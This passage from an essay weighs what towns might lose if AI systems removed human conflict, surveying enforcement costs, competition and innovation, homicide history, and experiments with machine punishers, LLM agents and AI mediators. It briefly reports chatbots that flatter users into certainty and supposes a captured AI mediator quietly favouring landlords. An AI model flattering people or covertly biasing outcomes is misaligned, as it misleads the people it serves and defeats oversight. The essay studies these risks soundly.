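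Laws also forbid many harmless acts. A pedestrian who crosses an empty street against the light at three in the morning endangers nobody, and a sensible police officer lets him go. An AI that enforced the letter of the law would fine him. The town could let the AI make exceptions, but then whoever controlled the exceptions would have a lot of power.

Monitoring would also produce false accusations. Stigler counted the conviction of innocent people, and the expense of defending them, among the costs of enforcement. Suppose that in the earlier example each 30-unit step also leads the town to accuse five innocent people, and that each false accusation does 10 units of harm, as much as an offence. The total burden of each step is then 80 units, and the town does best with three steps instead of four. If a false accusation does twice as much harm as an offence, two steps are best, as when enforcement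 was expensive. As crime falls, a larger share of accusations are false, because the system still checks everyone but there are fewer guilty people to find.

Besides making people safer, perfect enforcement would stop officials from using the law selectively against their enemies, which they can do when everybody breaks some law and the police catch only a few. If the system caught everyone, including officials, voters would soon demand the repeal of silly laws. But this requires a system that officials cannot switch off for themselves and their friends.

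Rulers who rely on human police also need some help from the public. Witnesses have to talk and victims have to report crimes, and Tyler finds that people are more willing to help when they think the authorities treat them fairly. A government with cameras everywhere would need much less help, so it would have less reason to be fair. Tyler warns that surveillance can win immediate obedience but doesn't convince people that the authorities deserve it, so the authorities have to keep watching indefinitely. But strict policing can also be fair. In one study he cites, police trained in fair treatment concentrated on high-crime areas, and crime fell while the public came to see the police as more legitimate.

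The kind of lawbreaking that Durkheim valued is harder to protect. In 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her seat on a segregated bus, and her arrest set off a boycott that lasted more than a year. She broke the law openly, so perfect detection would have made no difference. A system that prevented the offence, perhaps by refusing to let her board, would have left her supporters with no arrest to protest.

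Some people can defy a law only if nobody catches them. Sex between men was illegal in England until 1967. If an AI had detected every offence, far fewer men could have lived as couples, and fewer of their friends would have had reason to question the law. A town could preserve some of this freedom by keeping its AI out of private homes, but the AI would then miss much of the domestic violence.

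## Does innovation depend on rivalry?

An AI that ended people's quarrels might also make them less inventive, if they invent mainly to outdo one another. In *Idea for a Universal History* (1784), Immanuel Kant made an early case that they do. People want company, he thought, but they also want their own way and expect others to resist them. He called this "unsocial sociability". Without it, he thought, people would live as placidly as the sheep they herded, and their talents would never develop. He compared people to trees in a forest, which grow tall and straight because each has to reach past its neighbours for light. But the forest stands for a society under law, and Kant thought the same inclinations do good only where rules limit what rivals can do to one another.

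"Competition" can mean a contest under rules, a race for status or a war. Inventors have taken part in all three, but evidence that prizes encourage invention doesn't show that wars do.

### Paying people by rank

Suppose an extra unit of output is worth $10 to a firm. The firm could pay its workers $10 a unit, or it could pair them off and give a bonus to whoever produces more. If one more unit raises a worker's chance of winning by 2 percentage points, a bonus of $500 makes that unit worth 0.02 × $500 = $10 to him, the same as under per-unit pay. If luck matters more, so that the extra unit raises his chance by only 1 point, the bonus has to be $1,000 to give him the same incentive.

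Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, proved that when workers don't mind risk, pay by rank can be as efficient as pay by output. Pay by rank is useful to anyone who can tell which of two designs is better but not by how much. Some workers who dislike risk also prefer it, perhaps because a slump that hurts everyone leaves their rank unchanged.

The proof also implies that a sponsor who can measure results doesn't need a contest. A chemist who will get a million dollars for a working vaccine has a reason to look for one even if nobody else is trying.

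Contests, unlike pay by output, also tempt contestants to sabotage each other, because one can win by making the other do worse. Lazear analysed this in a later paper. Chemists in a laboratory that pays by rank may hide results from one another, and they will probably hide more if they hate one another.

### Too little competition, or too much

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) found in *Competition and Innovation* that as competition in an industry increases, innovation first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call an inverted U. They argue that the effect of competition depends on whether the firms in an industry are level with one another or one of them is ahead.

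This simplified version uses invented numbers. Each industry has two firms. A firm that is ahead earns 10 and a firm that is behind earns nothing. Two firms that are level earn 8 each if competition between them is weak, 6 if it is moderate and 2 if it is fierce. Each year, a firm has a 1% chance of innovating for every unit of earnings it would gain by doing so. A level firm that innovates moves ahead, and a firm that is behind draws level. A firm that is ahead has nothing more to gain.

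| Competition | Gain from moving ahead | Gain from drawing level | Level industries, out of 100 | Innovations a year in 100 industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 8 | 67 | 5.3 |
| Moderate | 4 | 6 | 43 | 6.9 |
| Fierce | 8 | 2 | 11 | 3.6 |

The number of level industries stops changing when as many become level each year as stop being level. Fierce competition makes level firms try hard to get ahead of each other, but it leaves few industries level. In most industries one firm is then ahead, and the other hardly tries to catch up because it would earn only 2 if it did.

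Aghion and colleagues tested their model on patents that British firms took out in the United States. The data fitted the model's predictions, including that the technological gap between leaders and followers grows with competition. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since some firms file them mainly to block rivals.

Aghion and Peter Howitt jointly received half of the 2025 Nobel memorial prize in economics for their broader theory of growth through "creative destruction", in which new products displace old ones (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*). Griffith and Van Reenen's *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* reviews the large literature that followed the theory, with an emphasis on the inverted U.

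Tests of the curve have had mixed results. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi found that competition among American manufacturers was associated with slightly less innovation, and suggested that American firms were further apart technologically than British ones. One study found that competition from Chinese imports increased patenting by European firms, and another found that it reduced patenting by American ones. The model can explain either result, because it predicts that competition increases innovation where firms are technologically level and reduces it where they are not. This makes the model hard to use as a guide unless somebody first measures how far apart the firms are.

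Daniel Gross found a similar pattern among individuals. He studied online contests in which companies offered a prize for the best logo and rated the entries as they came in. He used software to compare the images and tell whether a designer had tried something new or only adjusted an earlier entry. Designers with high ratings and no serious rival mostly made small adjustments. When they faced some strong competition, they were more likely to try something original, but when they faced a lot of it, they tended to stop submitting designs. Logos take hours rather than years to produce, so a drug company might respond differently. Still, the study is good evidence that a rival can make people more original, and the designers had no need to wish one another harm.

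### Both work harder and neither moves up

Robert Frank, the economist who imagined the thief and the briefcase, has written for decades about competition for relative position. In one of his examples, bull elk with large antlers win fights over mates, so antlers have grown over generations until they get in the way when wolves chase the elk through trees. If every bull's antlers shrank by half, the same bulls would win the fights and more bulls would escape the wolves.

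People can get into the same position. Suppose two colleagues want the same promotion, which is worth 10 to either of them. If they work equally long hours, each has an even chance, worth 5. If one works 60 hours a week and the other 40, the first is sure to get it. The extra 20 hours cost whoever works them 3 in lost sleep and family life. (These numbers are also invented.)

| What a colleague gets | If the other works 40 hours | If the other works 60 hours |
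|---|---|---|
| Works 40 hours | 5 | 0 |
| Works 60 hours | 7 | 2 |

Each does better by working 60 hours whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 2 instead of 5, and their chances of promotion are no better than when they worked 40. Status can work as a costly signal, and an employer may learn from long hours who is most committed, but not if everybody increases their hours by half.

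Whether the race is wasteful for everyone else depends on what the two colleagues do with the extra hours. Together they have lost 6. Nobody gained if they spent the time sitting in the office to be seen there, but if they spent it on a better treatment for malaria, the public may have gained thousands of times what they lost. The colleagues wanted status in both cases, so an AI that removed that wish would get rid of the pointless evenings and perhaps the malaria treatment too. The AI might do better to change what people get status for.

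Scientists compete for status by trying to publish first, and even this race has drawbacks. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists working out the structures of proteins. The most promising projects attracted the most competition, and researchers finished them faster but did them less well. Other scientists could use the results sooner, but some then had to redo the work properly.

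### War and the size of states

Some historians credit war, the hardest kind of rivalry to defend, with much of what we call civilisation. It may have forced societies to organise, apart from any effect it had on how people evolved to treat outsiders.

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested this idea on 373 societies from 35 regions, dating from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was, then looked for factors in one century that predicted these features in the next. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 candidate factors, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, human sacrifice and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing.

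Only agriculture and war predicted all three features consistently. The strongest predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. In the equation for a society's size, the arrival of both makes the society about twice as large in the following century as it would otherwise have been (an increase of 0.32 on a scale where each point means a tenfold increase, and 10^0.32 ≈ 2.1). The effect builds up over later centuries. In each major part of Eurasia, very large empires appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

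The spread of cavalry more likely caused the rise of large states than the reverse, because people without a state invented mounted warfare, on the steppe north of the Black Sea. But iron also made better farm tools, so the strongest predictor doesn't measure war alone. Turchin and colleagues reply that the arrival of horses predicts the timing of the great empires better than the arrival of iron does.

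Turchin and colleagues also infer how intense warfare was from a society's weapons and armour, and report that this estimate agrees closely with a separate measure of warfare. Other researchers could check the result with different data, but few have done so. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use the same databank, Seshat. The historian Walter Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, admires this kind of research but points out that it has trouble explaining the Inca empire, which became enormous without horses. Turchin and colleagues mention that the Incas had llamas to carry supplies, but Scheidel thinks this explains very little.

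Even if war made states larger, it didn't necessarily make them inventive. Several chiefdoms ruled the Hawaiian islands when Captain Cook arrived in 1778. Soon afterwards one ruler, Kamehameha, used Western weapons to unite the islands. His kingdom grew because of technology that other people had invented. Nor does a larger state necessarily make people better off. The Complexity Science Hub, where Turchin works, summarises his 2025 book as arguing that competition between societies led to larger-scale cooperation, but also to oppression and inequality.

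*Rise of the war machines* addresses invention more directly by examining what drove the development of weapons. The best predictors were the size of the world's population, how well regions were connected, and earlier advances such as riding and ironworking. The size and sophistication of individual states hardly mattered. People presumably wanted better weapons because they expected to fight, but they also relied on ideas from elsewhere to get them.

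### A divided continent

War can also end competition, because one side may win. Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that modern prosperity began in Europe because no empire on Rome's scale took over the continent again. Koyama (2021) traces this idea to Montesquieu and David Hume in *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*. Its recent supporters include the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who received the other half of the 2025 prize for work on the conditions for sustained technological progress.

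In Scheidel's account for Stanford News (2019), Europe broke up into "a violently competitive state system" that caused much suffering but encouraged innovation. This division could have encouraged innovation in several ways, some of which don't depend on violence.

In *The Great Escape*, a review of Scheidel's book, Turchin (2020) explains that rulers, nobles and commoners would each rather leave the costs of the state to the others, but fear of conquest by a dangerous neighbour forces them to compromise. States that fail to compromise may disappear, as Poland-Lithuania did when its neighbours divided it up in the eighteenth century. More often, states copy whatever seems to work for their rivals, including cannon, drill methods and ways of raising money.

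According to a Cato Institute review, Scheidel argues that Europe's competing states also gave dissidents, minorities and owners of capital somewhere else to go. Traders could choose between routes, which kept tolls down. Rulers who could not easily raise taxes had to bargain with their nobles, and Koyama thinks this later made their states stronger.

The Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes a version of the argument that gives competition a smaller role. In this version, Europe's division did not actively drive innovation, but helped new ideas mainly by preventing conservatives everywhere from suppressing them together. If this is right, a heretical author needed a second country with a printing press, but the two countries didn't have to be at war. Hostility may still have protected him, since a friendly neighbour would have been more willing to send him back.

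Evidence from outside Europe gives the thesis some support. Turchin points to China's Warring States period, which produced Confucianism, Taoism and other schools of thought. He also cites a history of firearms that found that gunpowder weapons developed rapidly when China was divided and hardly at all when it was united. In Europe, classical Greece and medieval northern Italy were also divided and creative.

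A list of creative periods can mislead without a matching list of divided places that invented little. According to Turchin, southern India and Southeast Asia, like western Europe, had no succession of great empires, yet the industrial revolution didn't begin in either. Koyama describes the thesis as a claim that division was necessary for Europe's rise, which allows for other causes, such as England's plentiful coal and western Europe's relatively easy access to the Americas. Turchin notes that an explanation based on something unique to Europe can't be tested, because Europe is unique in countless ways.

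The evidence also has a survivorship problem. We can study what the winners of Europe's wars invented, but not what the losers would have invented if they had survived, or what the dead soldiers might have done. Armies also used up people and money that could have gone to other things. Koyama estimates that Sweden had 8.5% of its population under arms in 1707, compared with less than 1% in most farming societies. Sweden could not keep this up, and its military power collapsed later in the century. The Roman Republic was at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BCE, and the result was the kind of empire that Scheidel thinks Europe was lucky to escape.

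Some achievements depended on unity and peace. China's Grand Canal, 1,776 kilometres long, let people move heavy goods between north and south, and Turchin says political unification made it possible. In Europe, the great powers fought one another much less between 1815 and 1914 than in the century before, and the telegraph, the electric light and the germ theory of disease all date from those years. This shows that invention can speed up while fighting declines. But the powers were still rivals and kept large armies, so it doesn't prove that invention would have continued without any threat of war.

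### Would invention survive without enemies?

Contests and rewards clearly encourage some kinds of invention, although too much competition can discourage people. The evidence that hostility adds anything is much weaker. Fear of conquest probably made some rulers adopt better institutions and weapons, but firms, designers and scientists also copy successful rivals, even though no one is threatening to kill them. An AI that prevented wars while leaving people free to compete would probably not make them less inventive, and it would save the lives of many potential inventors.

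An AI could do more damage by making people agreeable. Scheidel describes an academic field in which almost nobody is fighting and useful ideas still fail to spread. He looked up the 20 most recent works that cited one of Turchin's books, and only one was about history. Most historians ignore this research, and the researchers make little effort to reach historians. He also mentions advisers who talked a doctoral student in archaeology out of a study based on Turchin's theories. If an AI made students more willing to please their advisers, it would reduce conflict but probably also prevent some good research. A stubborn student needs the nerve to disagree and another department to go to, but doesn't need an enemy.

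AI systems now produce research, which weakens part of the case for human rivalry. People may need competition to make them work hard enough, but that matters less when a machine can do the work without it. Rivalry has not removed the barriers between historians and the scientists who analyse history with data, but Scheidel suggests that AI may help to lower them.

The companies that build these systems still compete, and people still decide what to fund, so the incentives described by Aghion and colleagues haven't gone away. The argument about suppression may become more important. In a divided Europe, an author whose work was banned by one ruler could look for another. If a few similar AI systems did most of the world's research, they might all overlook the same idea, and one company or government might be able to stop them all from pursuing an idea it opposed. People with an unpopular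 theory would then need a laboratory, or an AI, that somebody else controlled.

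## Can courts, mediators and machines do the same work?

The *substitution argument* holds that people can give up a conflict behaviour without losing anything if something else achieves the same result with less harm. For example, a landlord who expects a judge to make him pay returns deposits as reliably as one who fears that a tenant will break his window, and no property is damaged.

An aligned AI could use this argument to justify removing a great deal of conflict, and it would often be right. But a quarrel may serve several purposes at once, and a substitute has to serve all of them. When the Thames Town tenant objected, he got 1,100 yuan back and some practice at arguing his case, and anyone who heard about it learned something about his landlord. A system that calculated every deposit and transferred the money automatically would have paid him just as well, but he wouldn't have had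 the practice and nobody would have learned about the landlord.

### Six centuries of fewer killings

In the biggest attempt at substitution so far, European states took over the punishment of killers from victims' families. In 1278, royal judges in London reviewed the previous 25 years and recorded 145 homicides in a city of about 40,000 people, or roughly 15 a year per 100,000. A typical case began with a quarrel, and two began after a game of chess.

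*Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner, 2003) combines about 390 local estimates of homicide rates with modern national statistics. The European average fell from 41 killings per 100,000 people in the fifteenth century to 1.4 in the twentieth, but the timing of the decline differed greatly between regions.

| Killings a year per 100,000 people | England | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 56 |
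| 16th century | 7 | 47 |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 18 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

Some historians think the medieval figures are too high. Fourteenth-century Oxford had about 6,000 inhabitants, so each killing added about 17 per 100,000 to its rate. The researcher who calculated a rate of 110 for the city left out two of his six years of records, because they contained few killings and he thought they were incomplete. Rates based on trials, however, can be far too low, since perhaps only one homicide in ten in Amsterdam led to a suspect in court. Modern medicine saves many people who would once have died of their wounds, but it had little effect before the late nineteenth century, by which time most of the fall had happened. Although the size of the fall is uncertain, it is hard to doubt that northern Europe had become fairly peaceful by the eighteenth century. Sweden's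 national death statistics show a rate of only 1.3 in 1754.

Most historians who try to explain the fall start from the sociologist Norbert Elias. He thought people learned to control themselves because states gradually monopolised force and trade made them depend on more and more strangers.

In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had called his family villains. The judges considered this an "honorable manslaughter". Oechen paid a fine to the dead man's family and went on to live a respectable life. Most people then thought a family was entitled to avenge a killing, and courts often helped the two families agree on a payment instead. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges in much of Europe stopped reconciling families and began to punish killers as criminals. The new courts could deter killing, but hanging a killer did not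 do everything the old settlements had done, such as sometimes providing money for the victim's widow.

Eisner concludes that the fall in homicide corresponds better with trust than with coercion, though he warns that most explanations were devised after the fact. Some Italian cities had one policeman for every 145 inhabitants, and others one for every 800, but everyday violence continued. Killings fell early in England, which had a small bureaucracy and few armed men, and in the Low Countries, which were a loose association of largely independent units. Peter Blastenbrei, a historian who studied Rome, suggests that northerners gradually came to accept the state as legitimate while a deep rupture remained between southerners and their rulers. Italian authorities had the means to suppress violence but did not offer justice that people trusted.

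Trade alone doesn't explain the pattern well either. Florence and Venice were great commercial cities in the late Middle Ages, but estimates for these two cities, Bologna and Valencia range from 10 to 150 killings per 100,000 people.

The evidence for self-control is more suggestive. In *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, a set of slides, Eisner tests the idea that reading trained people to restrain themselves. Between 1450 and 1800, differences in the number of books printed per person accounted for 54% of the variation in homicide rates across regions and periods. But places with more books probably differed in many other ways, including the quality of their courts. From about the mid-seventeenth century, northern Europeans also became less alarmed by insults. This matters for the substitution argument because a man who no longer feels he must answer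 an insult with violence doesn't need a court as a substitute.

Trust can also come from racial and religious solidarity against a common enemy. The historian Randolph Roth found that homicide in New England fell sharply between 1630 and 1800, and that neither stronger courts nor better policing explained the fall. It coincided with intense Protestant and racial solidarity among colonists fighting Native Americans and the French. Roth later argued, in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *US Homicide in Historical Perspective* (2024), that successful nation building is the key to low homicide. The colonists may have killed one another less partly because they were fighting other people, in which case one kind of conflict had replaced another.

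The change is also not permanent. *Modernity Strikes Back* (Eisner, 2008) examines a rise in violence across the Western world from the early 1960s to the early 1990s, when every country affected had courts and professional police. Where courts hardly function, the old behaviour persists or returns. Eisner writes that "if the state doesn't punish somebody else will". His slides include a rough calculation for Honduras, which had 80 murders a year per 100,000 people and, he assumes, about 80 people per 100,000 in prison for murder. That works out to an average of one year in prison per murder.

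Courts replaced most private vengeance in Europe, which saved an enormous number of lives. But the change took centuries, and it worked best where people regarded the courts as their own. To repeat this success, an AI would have to earn people's trust before asking them to give up their own means of redress.

### Who would you rather have punish you?

Machines might make this easier if people think of them as impartial. In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) let people who had broken a rule choose whether a person or a computer would punish them. In each round of a public goods game, four players received 200 points each, and the rule was to contribute all of them. Every point in the pot returned half a point to each player, so a player who held back 100 gained 50. The human punisher was a fifth player who watched the game.

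In one version, the human watcher and the computer both had to follow the same penalty table, under which a player who had contributed 100 lost 95 points. In another, that player lost either 95 or 150 points. The human watcher chose which, while the computer picked at random. In a third, players did not know how large the penalty would be.

Players who had held back a lot tended to prefer the computer when they were unsure how severe the penalty would be. Perhaps they expected a person to be angry with them. The watchers were generally reluctant to hand the decision to the computer, but less so when they had no choice about the penalty.

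Afterwards, the punished players rated how fair their penalty was. Their ratings were similar for people and computers, except that a mild penalty seemed fairer when a human had chosen it. A human who chose a mild penalty had decided against a harsher one, whereas the computer chose at random. Players had picked their own punisher, so those who rated a human may have thought better of human judgement from the start. Still, the result suggests it would be sensible for a machine to apply fixed penalties and for a person to have the power to reduce them.

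People may also favour a machine because they don't want to punish the wrong person themselves. In *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2017), participants in a public goods game voted on whether to punish one another or leave it to a central authority. In some versions, each contribution had a 10% chance of being reported incorrectly. At that rate, a group of four honest contributors would see at least one false report in about a third of rounds (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Participants greatly preferred whichever system had better information, but errors reduced support for punishing one another more than they reduced support for the central authority.

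In *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* (2023), a later version of this research, a computer played the authority. Markussen and colleagues report that people's reluctance to punish on unreliable evidence may lead them to choose the computer even when it makes just as many mistakes. An innocent player loses the same amount either way. The computer relieves the other players of feeling responsible, which benefits them but not the person wrongly fined. Fewer people may also ask whether the fine was right.

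### Adding a machine to the group

An enforcer is useful only if people keep cooperating when it is present. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three, each with a bot as the fourth player. They told some groups that the bot was a human and others that it was an AI. The bot either always contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round.

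The label made no detectable difference. In both conditions people began by contributing 40 to 50 of their 100 tokens and ended at 30 to 40, and the average contributions in the two conditions differed by less than half a token. The data rule out, with reasonable confidence, an effect of more than about 4 tokens. In both conditions, people gave more after rounds in which the others had given more.

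Players saw only the group's total, however, so nobody could tell what the bot had done. Whether the bot contributed everything or nothing had no significant effect on the others. The game also had no punishment. The experiment shows that people will cooperate in a group that includes a machine they can't single out, but not that they would accept its discipline. In the survey afterwards, most people who thought they had played with an AI said they would not blame it for the group's failures. That could become a problem if an AI ran the town's fines.

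*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) did include sanctions. Nearly 2,000 people played 20 rounds in groups of four. All the players were human, but the researchers told some of them that their three partners were machines. Any difference in behaviour between those players and the rest therefore came from what they believed about their partners, not from how machines play.

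People contributed about 3 fewer tokens per round when they thought their partners were machines. The gap remained when players could either reward or punish one another, and disappeared only when they could do both. Players used just 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, so the possibility of punishment mattered more than the penalties themselves.

When only rewards were available, people who thought humans had rewarded them kept their contributions steady, while those who thought machines had rewarded them tended to contribute less in the next round, as if to find out how little they could give and still get the reward. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs a separate test. If it holds up, a machine's approval gives people less reason to behave well than a neighbour's does, and a town that relied on machine approval would also need penalties.

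### Language models with the power to punish

The computer in Locci and Massoni's game followed a table or picked at random. People in a town might prefer a language model that can consider the circumstances, but they would then need to know how the model uses its discretion.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each copy chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took away 3. They counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. They compared the results with a 2006 experiment in which people moved over time to the group with rewards and punishments.

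| | Average contribution out of 20 | Share free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
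| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 models reason at length before they answer, and as a group they cooperated less. o1-mini's explanations included the statement that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. But reasoning did not always lead to free-riding, since o3-mini never did so at its medium setting. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting each come from a single game.

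Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people did the reverse. Favouring rewards can leave a group with many more tokens, because a reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four. The experiment doesn't establish whether the cooperative models would be good at keeping order without punishment. Copies of Llama that played only with each other never met a free-rider, so we don't know how they would have responded to one.

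Another experiment, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), used the same rules as the public goods games that Herrmann and colleagues ran around the world. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The option to punish raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the models' contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens.

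Three of the six model sizes also punished players more heavily if they had contributed more. In people, this antisocial punishment is often retaliation, but the models showed no sign of retaliating. In two of the three sizes, the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had punished anyone. The largest model tended to punish low contributors instead. Teo warns that these patterns changed with the wording of the instructions, and that the software counted any reply it couldn't read as a decision not to punish.

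All of these models are old, and current ones may behave differently. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso that compared 25 models across 38 games and found that the most cooperative model cooperated 48 times as much as the least. Unlike Qwen, many of those models also stopped cooperating in the last round of a game. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to another. A town that wanted a language model to enforce its rules would have to test the exact model it planned to use, against people who cheat as well as people who don't, and retest it whenever the developer changed it.

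### Mediators and advisers

Most private quarrels need a settlement more than a penalty. One of the best-known attempts to use a machine to help people agree is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a public question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to choose a draft, which the members criticise and the system then revises.

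Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process than before. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The questions concerned public policy, so nobody had to pay anything as a result. The AI mediators of 2026 described earlier deal with disputes between two parties instead, and have done well at calming people and preparing them for mediation.

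None of these experiments gave either side a strong reason to refuse a settlement. A landlord who has already kept the deposit has one, because he keeps the money until there is a settlement. An AI mediator can find a fair figure and propose it politely, but a landlord who knows that his tenant will not sue, complain or warn others can decline, like a Mentawai pig thief with no angry owner to fear. An AI that replaces revenge with mediation also has to make sure that people can easily and affordably go to court if mediation fails.

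Changing what people see can reduce hostility before any dispute starts. In a ten-day experiment during the 2024 American presidential campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-order the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers on the social network X. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic conduct. The extension moved these posts down for some volunteers, who felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and up for others, who felt colder by a similar amount.

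This is a small but real effect for ten days, and the volunteers had agreed to it. Since the method works in both directions, whoever controls the ranking can also use it to stir people up. Ranking by hostility also demotes posts whether or not their hostility is deserved. Few people would miss a call for violence against voters, but a town that ranked its neighbourhood feed the same way would bury an angry and accurate account of a dishonest landlord along with the abuse.

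Machines have so far been worst at replacing people as advisers. Many people now take their quarrels to a chatbot instead of a friend or relative. As described earlier, Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a flattering model made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. A chatbot gets only one side of the story, from the person whose approval it was trained to win. A friend may flatter too, but she may also know the other person, and she will have to deal with both of them afterwards. If both parties to a quarrel consult flattering assistants, each will arrive at mediation more certain of being right, and an AI mediator will have to counteract that.

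Developers can build models that flatter less, but the participants trusted the flattering one more, which gives companies a reason to keep it.

### What a substitute can leave out

A person who takes the trouble to object sends others a message by doing so. Even a system that punished fairly and settled disputes well might fail to send that message, because a machine risks nothing when it punishes. In the experiments with human and automated punishers, people thought leniency was fairer when a person had chosen it, and they seemed less inclined to repay a reward they thought came from a machine. Both results hint that people notice the difference. Alam and Rai found that paying human punishers can also weaken the message. These are small effects in games played for tokens or a few dollars. Hardly anyone needs the message when a rule is uncontroversial, as with a parking fine, but it matters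 more when a community is still working out what it will tolerate.

People also learn to settle disputes by taking part in them. The members of a group that uses the Habermas Machine never speak to one another, because the system collects their written views and returns a statement. The process is calm and quick, but nobody has to listen to an angry person or admit a mistake to someone's face. At an Enga village court, dozens of bystanders watch people reach a settlement, and some help to pay for it. None of the AI mediation experiments described here followed people long enough to find out whether they became worse at handling quarrels without AI. Until somebody does this research, an AI that prepares people to negotiate for themselves is safer than one that negotiates for them.

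Practice matters most if the system breaks down. Suppose that wrongs and feuds do 60 units of harm a year in a town where people enforce norms themselves. An AI system would halve this to 30, but it fails completely in one year out of 20. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Harm in a normal year | Harm in a year of failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People enforce norms themselves | 60 | – | 60 |
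| AI system, and people can still take over | 30 | 60 | 31.5 |
| AI system, and people have lost the ability | 30 | 1,000 | 78.5 |

The system leaves the town much better off if people can take over when it fails, but worse off than having no system if they can't, even though it works perfectly 95% of the time. The town breaks even when the harm in the year of failure is 630. It could also give up as much as 47 units a year to keep people in practice and still do better than if it let them forget.

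Nobody knows how quickly people lose this ability, or how bad a year without it would be. The experiments in Zurich and Istanbul gave conflicting results on how well groups recover from a period without sanctions, and the police strike in Ceará suggests that a sudden failure could be dangerous. A town would want people to remember how to complain, testify and mediate, but would not need them to remember how to shoot each other.

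If a property company gained control of the system, residents would find that harder to detect than a breakdown. The system might go on settling disputes as promptly and politely as before, but give landlords slightly more of each deposit, and no single tenant could tell. The town could guard against this by sending a random tenth of all disputes to human mediators and comparing the results. If tenants recovered much more when humans handled the dispute, the town would have reason to investigate. This would also ensure that some people in the town always knew how to do the job.

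## Is a useful behaviour worth keeping, and who may decide?

Suppose a town finds that its tenants' grudges keep its landlords honest better than any court or machine does. The town then has a reason to keep the grudges, but it must also consider what they do to the people who hold them and to landlords who don't deserve them. Usefulness also isn't the only reason to keep something. Grief does nothing for a dead friend, but few people would want an AI to remove it for that reason.

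### What evolution can't settle

A behaviour may have helped our ancestors reproduce without being good. Bostrom and Ord point out in *The Reversal Test* (2006) that capacities for rape, plunder and cruelty may well have helped in this way, yet they are disastrous for human welfare. Usefulness today is more relevant, but a behaviour is always useful to particular people. The Turkana raid more effectively because they punish deserters, but the neighbours whose cattle they steal would be better off if deserters went unpunished.

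Some philosophers instead use evolution to discredit a value. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain these *debunking arguments* with an imaginary pill. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck (one species is native there), but you have lost your reason for holding it.

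If people who hit back were safer, natural selection would have favoured a feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whether or not they deserve it. In that case, the feeling is poor evidence that they do. Dale and Saad list retribution among the values that philosophers have tried to debunk in this way.

The argument that revenge is suspect because it evolved works just as well against peaceful values. The philosopher Richard Joyce thinks our moral sense as a whole evolved to foster cooperation. If so, sympathy, fairness and the dislike of bloodshed are as suspect as revenge. A designer who dismissed revenge because it evolved, but told an AI to promote harmony because harmony feels right, would be applying the argument inconsistently. The most ambitious form of the argument would leave an AI with no more reason to prefer peace than war.

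Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that one value, universal benevolence, survives the evolutionary argument while egoism does not, because evolution would hardly have favoured people who cared about every stranger as much as about themselves. An AI that accepted this could keep benevolence and drop revenge. But evolution also favoured love of one's own children, and few people want to lose that. Dale and Saad similarly worry that an AI trained to reject prejudice against outsiders might go on to reject well-founded beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

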